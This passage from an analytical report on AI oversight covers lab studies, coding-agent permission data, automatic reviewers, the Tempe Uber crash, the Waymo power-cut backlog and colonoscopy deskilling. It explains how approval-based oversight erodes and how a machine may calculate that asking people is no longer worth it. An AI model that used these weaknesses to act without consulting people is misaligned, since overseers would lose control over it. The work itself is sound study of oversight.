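Jamieson and Skraaning, who have debated this evidence with other human-factors researchers, doubt that it can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should develop principles by observing the complex settings themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of AI agent oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

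Laboratory experiments probably overstate how well people oversee reliable machines in one respect. In the Python study, four of every six tasks contained a defect, and participants knew that researchers were watching. Someone who has seen a year of good work has much less reason to look for an error. The experiments may understate oversight in other respects, because a student in an experiment lacks a professional's training and fear of the consequences.

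None of the experiments lasted long enough to test for a slow loss of skill. The direction of the short-term effects is well supported, since people missed errors made by usually reliable machines in pilots' tasks, driving and programming. The sizes of these effects don't transfer to other settings, so six programmers catching 9% of hidden defects is no reason to expect a campus operator to catch 9% of dangerous crossings.

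### What this does to a system that learns from approvals

The Python participants handed in 43 pieces of code with a silent defect. An agent that learned from people's acceptances how much autonomy to take would have recorded these as 43 approvals, and discarding the low-confidence approvals would have removed only 9. Because the same people readily caught visible defects, they would have corrected the agent for those while approving many of the silent ones, and it would have gained more autonomy where its mistakes were hardest to see.

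A better filter might compare each approval with that person's usual approvals. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, 0.93 points higher out of 5 on the one they caught. A system could give less weight to an approval that came faster than usual for that person, or that they rated as less thorough than usual. The study did not test this, since it looked for signs of good checking but did not train an agent on them.

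The second problem is that the system changes the person whose answers it learned from. Competence-aware planners assume that people's responses follow a fixed pattern. But once the robot stops asking on clear mornings, its operator sees only the rare and difficult cases. She then has less recent practice, and is less prepared when a request arrives, than when the robot learned to predict her.

The earlier parked-van example shows how this affects the value of asking. There is a 5% chance of a hidden car. A safe crossing scores 10 points, a collision loses 100, and asking loses 1 for the time and bother. Suppose the operator approves every safe crossing and refuses a share c of the dangerous ones.

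Ask first: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (1 − c) × (−100) = 4.5 + 5c

Crossing without asking is worth 4.5, so the question is worth 5c. The shares below are borrowed from the Python study for illustration.

| Share of dangerous crossings she refuses | Value of asking, before the 1 point for time and bother |
|---|---|
| All | 5 |
| Half | 2.5 |
| One in eleven | 0.45 |

If the robot keeps its old estimate of her reliability, it goes on asking and relies on her check, which now catches few mistakes. If it learns that she has become less reliable, it decides that asking is no longer worthwhile and crosses on its own. Neither response restores her judgment, which weakened partly because the robot asked her so rarely.

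Practice can restore some of the operator's ability to catch failures, and may be worthwhile given the danger. In the earlier fog example, the loss from supervising one crossing is 1 unit and the expected loss from an unsupervised foggy crossing is 500. If practice raised her catch rate in fog from one in eleven to one half, it would reduce the expected loss by about 205 units per foggy crossing. If one crossing in 1,000 is foggy, that reduction would offset the loss from having her supervise about one clear crossing in five.

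That figure depends on whether clear crossings prepare her for foggy ones, and they may not. In the 1996 experiment, people practiced manual control on the same task they later monitored, so recorded or simulated foggy crossings would be safer. Either way, someone has to schedule the practice, because the planner would count it as waste.

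## Records of deployed systems

Unlike laboratory studies, records of systems in use cover months of ordinary work with real consequences, but nobody holds the conditions constant. Four such records give some evidence of how oversight changes as people come to rely on a machine. They concern programming assistants, a fatal crash in Arizona, a power cut that stranded driverless taxis in San Francisco, and Polish doctors who used AI to look for growths in the bowel.

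Users, companies or clinics decided how much each of these machines did alone, whereas a competence-aware system learns this from approvals. The records are therefore evidence of how people behave once a machine needs less input from them, but only indirect evidence about machines that learn from that behaviour.

### Coding agents

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Claude Code asked for approval by default until August 2026, though users could switch to automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

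| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The people who give the agent the most freedom also stop it most often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for the delivery robot, experienced users have moved from approval to supervision with override. Anthropic therefore advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

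The agent also stops itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to seek approval before an action in 11%. These results are what one would expect if the agent asks more when it is less sure. But Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may prompt some of them.

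### Watching more or checking less

The technology news site The Decoder gave less weight to the interruptions, concluding that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupt 9% of turns, up from 5%, and this rise is weak evidence that anyone is watching more closely.

Longer turns alone could account for the whole rise in the share of turns interrupted. If a user has the same chance of interrupting in every minute, a 5% chance over one turn becomes 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% over a turn twice as long. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, they would interrupt more turns without paying any more attention.

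Interruption rates also leave out refusals, which are another way to intervene. If a new user gets five requests per turn and refuses 3% of them, the average rate for Claude Code users, she refuses at least one request in 14% of turns, in addition to the 5% she interrupts. A user who approves everything automatically has no requests to refuse, so she may intervene less overall even though she interrupts 9% of turns.

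Users often interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with oversight. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements.

Two more explanations from Anthropic are that experienced users take on harder tasks and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. The groups may also have differed from the start, since anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months studied averaged about five a day. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That could mean the agent needed less correction, people checked less, or both.

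Later data suggest that people check individual actions less. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Most requests are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct. But under the 5% standard used for the simulated overtaking car, a 3% refusal rate would have been low enough to give the agent full autonomy.

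Anthropic tested whether people review permission requests carefully before approving them. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Real users may do better because, unlike the testers, they are working on their own projects and have something to lose. They may also do worse, because they have usually seen far more than 50 harmless requests.

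*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which might make it unnecessary to read every request. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave the agent more autonomy tended to review its requests less closely, and did not compensate by using more safeguards.

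The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

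In the survey, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, accounted for only 2%. A competence-aware system, by contrast, is supposed to set its autonomy according to the situation.

The answers are self-reports from one point in time. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may have shifted their attention from approving requests to monitoring, but they leave the question open. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)* notes that nobody had previously studied how developers decide on individual permission requests as they arrive.

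Both readings are partly right. People still check whether the agent is doing the right job, but they often don't check whether a particular step is dangerous. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual actions. The developers in the survey most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Watching the agent can't replace checking a step beforehand if the step is irreversible, because the damage happens before the watcher can interrupt. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible.

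### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI use a second AI system to judge most requests. Anthropic made this the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. In a test of 1,053 commands, its automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having a person review every command after the check would have added very little.

OpenAI's version, for its coding agent Codex, has a similar effect on how often people hear from the agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would interrupt the user. The automatic reviewer approves 713 and denies 7. The agent finds a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 denied actions, so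 the user gets 3 requests instead of 720.

This is a larger drop in consultation than any of the simulated robots achieved, and it came from a product decision, not from the agent learning about its user. Both companies sell these products and gain when agents run for longer, but the comparison with people is hard to dismiss when people catch one dangerous command in seven. The companies have not shown how well users handle the three requests that remain. Users may take them more seriously because they are rare, or may no longer know enough about the agent's work to judge them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

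### One operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to supervise the software and take over if it failed, but had not designed the software to alert her. Whenever the software was driving, Uber also disabled the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

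The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* in 2019. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. She had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device and didn't see the pedestrian, Herzberg, in time.

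It also held Uber responsible for how it managed its operators. The company could review their behavior after a trip but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators in each car to one, while General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two. The unit that ran the tests had no formal safety plan. According to Streetsblog (2019), Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be.

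A second operator gives some protection even if neither is very attentive. If each independently looked away a third of the time, both would be looking away only a ninth of the time. In practice they might get distracted together, or each might rely on the other to pay attention. But a second operator can also notice that the first is watching a video, and nobody was in a position to do so that evening.

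On the same trip, a competence-aware car would have wrongly counted the operator's nineteen minutes of silence as evidence that it needed less supervision, even though she was looking at a screen.

An accident investigation starts from a crash, so it can't show how often other operators were distracted on trips that ended safely, or whether a second operator would have prevented this one. It also doesn't establish that Uber removed the second operator because it had come to trust the car. The record shows most clearly that an overseer's presence doesn't guarantee oversight. The operator had working controls in front of her, but she had to be watching the road to use them in time.

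Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, better software would have saved her even if the operator had been no more attentive. It would also have made failures rarer, giving later operators less reason to watch.

### When every car asks at once

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with no operator on board. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and left traffic lights dark across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes the taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

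Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally ask for confirmation before they proceed. On the day of the power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The power cut caused a concentrated spike in requests, which led to a backlog, and in some cases the slow responses added to the congestion. As the power cut went on, Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and later returned them to their depots in waves.

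In the off-switch game, a machine should request human input when it is unsure, and here the cars did so in an unusual situation. But the game has one machine and one person who answers immediately. A fleet shares a limited number of people, and a power cut makes many cars unsure at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote helpers. Each request takes a helper 30 seconds, so the team can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car has a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute, which makes about 10 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, the team will almost never get 40 requests in a minute.

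Now suppose a power cut raises each car's chance of asking to 6% a minute. The team gets 60 requests a minute and can answer 40, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue don't send new requests, so it stops growing when the cars still moving send exactly 40 a minute:

(1,000 − 333) × 0.06 ≈ 40

At that point about 333 cars, a third of the fleet, are standing still, and each waits more than eight minutes for an answer. The cars have become only six times as likely to ask. (These figures are invented, since Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the number of staff.)

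Doubling the team would clear this queue. But on an ordinary day, requests would keep only about 5 of the 40 helpers busy, and the rest would have the idle job that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

A long wait can also remove a car's reason to ask. In the parked-van example, an answer was worth 5 points and the time and bother of asking took away 1. If each minute of waiting in a junction loses 1 point, an eight-minute wait loses more than the answer is worth, so by its own calculation the car should go ahead alone. A car that considers only its own wait also ignores the delay its question adds for the cars behind it in the queue. Human oversight can therefore fail in an emergency, when people can't keep up with the questions, even if every car's objective normally gives it a good reason to ask.

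Stopping was a poor fallback here, because a taxi stopped in a junction blocks traffic, perhaps including an ambulance. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking one another, so helpers may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. A better system might apply one answer to every car at the same junction, or move the most valuable questions to the front of the queue. Either change would increase the capacity of the same 20 people.

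Waymo chose to reduce the cars' requests for human confirmation. It said it had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed the cars, and would now give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". A car with data showing a district-wide power cut has less reason for uncertainty than one that detects only a single dark signal, so some of the requests were probably unnecessary. But the change also removes human checks in the kind of rare event that overwhelmed them.

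Waymo's 7,000 crossings may be too few to justify dropping the checks. Even if none of them led to a serious accident, the 3/n formula for a record with no accidents gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 2,300 on the chance of one per crossing. The formula also assumes that the crossings were independent, but they all happened in one city on one day, and remote staff had confirmed some of them. Waymo doesn't report how often an answer from staff changed what a car did, which is needed to tell whether the checks were worth keeping.

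The company kept control of the fleet as a whole, because the people who couldn't answer every car in time could still order all the cars to pull over.

### Doctors on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

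| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). It fell in all four centres, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it.

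The main difficulty in attributing the drop to the AI is that the centres' workload rose at nearly the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the AI's arrival, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the drop. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed.

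The third row of the table supports this doubt. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than they had before AI was introduced, though that difference could be chance. Lost skill should matter less when AI marks the growths, but tiredness or a different mix of patients would lower the rate with or without AI.

The doctors also still did 47% of their examinations unaided after the AI arrived, far more hands-on work than the short period per shift that Bainbridge recommended. If AI caused the drop, working unaided about half the time did not prevent it, which would weaken the case for keeping operators in practice with an occasional manual task. The amount of unaided work is also a reason to suspect a cause other than lost practice, such as the workload or a lapse of attention on the days without AI.

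Other results make it unclear how much the drop affected patients' health. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in 6 examinations before and 8 after. Rates fell most at the centres where they started highest, which often happens by chance after an unusually good period. The study did not measure how long doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

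In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

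| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. In the Polish data, AI lowered the odds of finding an adenoma by an estimated 31%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range runs from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise, so a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

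Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect may fade once people stop expecting help. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and may never have relied on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths. Since the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, small adenomas may account for much of the drop in their detection.

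Both studies measured how well doctors found growths with the system off, so neither tested oversight directly. When the system is on, the doctor's job as overseer is to find the growths it misses. The ability to find growths without the system matters when it breaks down, but a doctor might keep that ability and still stop looking beyond the marked spots while the system is on.

### The four records and the three kinds of erosion

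| Record | Less consultation | Less reason for the machine to defer | Less ability to step in well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Yes, because users and developers changed the settings | No sign; the agent asks more on harder tasks | Yes for dangerous commands, less clearly for plans |
| Tempe crash | Does not apply; the car wasn't designed to ask | Does not apply | Yes, for one distracted operator |
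| San Francisco power cut | Consultation rose sharply, then Waymo moved to reduce it | No sign; some cars asked at dark signals | Yes, for lack of time |
| Polish colonoscopies | Does not apply; the doctor always decides | Does not apply | Possibly, and perhaps only while AI is in use |

The off-switch game concerns the middle column, and the records contain almost no evidence about it because logs don't show why a machine asks. A model may ask because it was trained to, as Anthropic trains its models to do when a task is ambiguous. In the two records where the machine could ask, it consulted people more when its situation was harder or stranger, so neither supports the fear that a capable machine asks least where it matters most. The studies of agents that predict their own success give better grounds for that fear, and usage data would not show the questions that an overconfident agent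 never asked.

The four records come closest to agreeing on people's reduced ability to respond, though the causes differ. The paid testers approved without thinking, the operator in Tempe looked at her phone, and the remote staff in San Francisco had too many cars to answer. The cause in the colonoscopy study is still disputed. More practice might help the doctors and perhaps the testers, but it would not have helped the remote staff, who had no time to answer.

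In the coding and taxi records, the systems then consulted people less because people had responded poorly. Anthropic cited the testers' 13.6% when it stopped sending most requests to users, and Waymo gave its cars more freedom at dark signals after its staff fell behind. Neither change required the machine to become more confident of what people wanted. The companies reasoned like a machine in the off-switch game that faces an unreliable person, and concluded that many of the questions were no longer worth asking.
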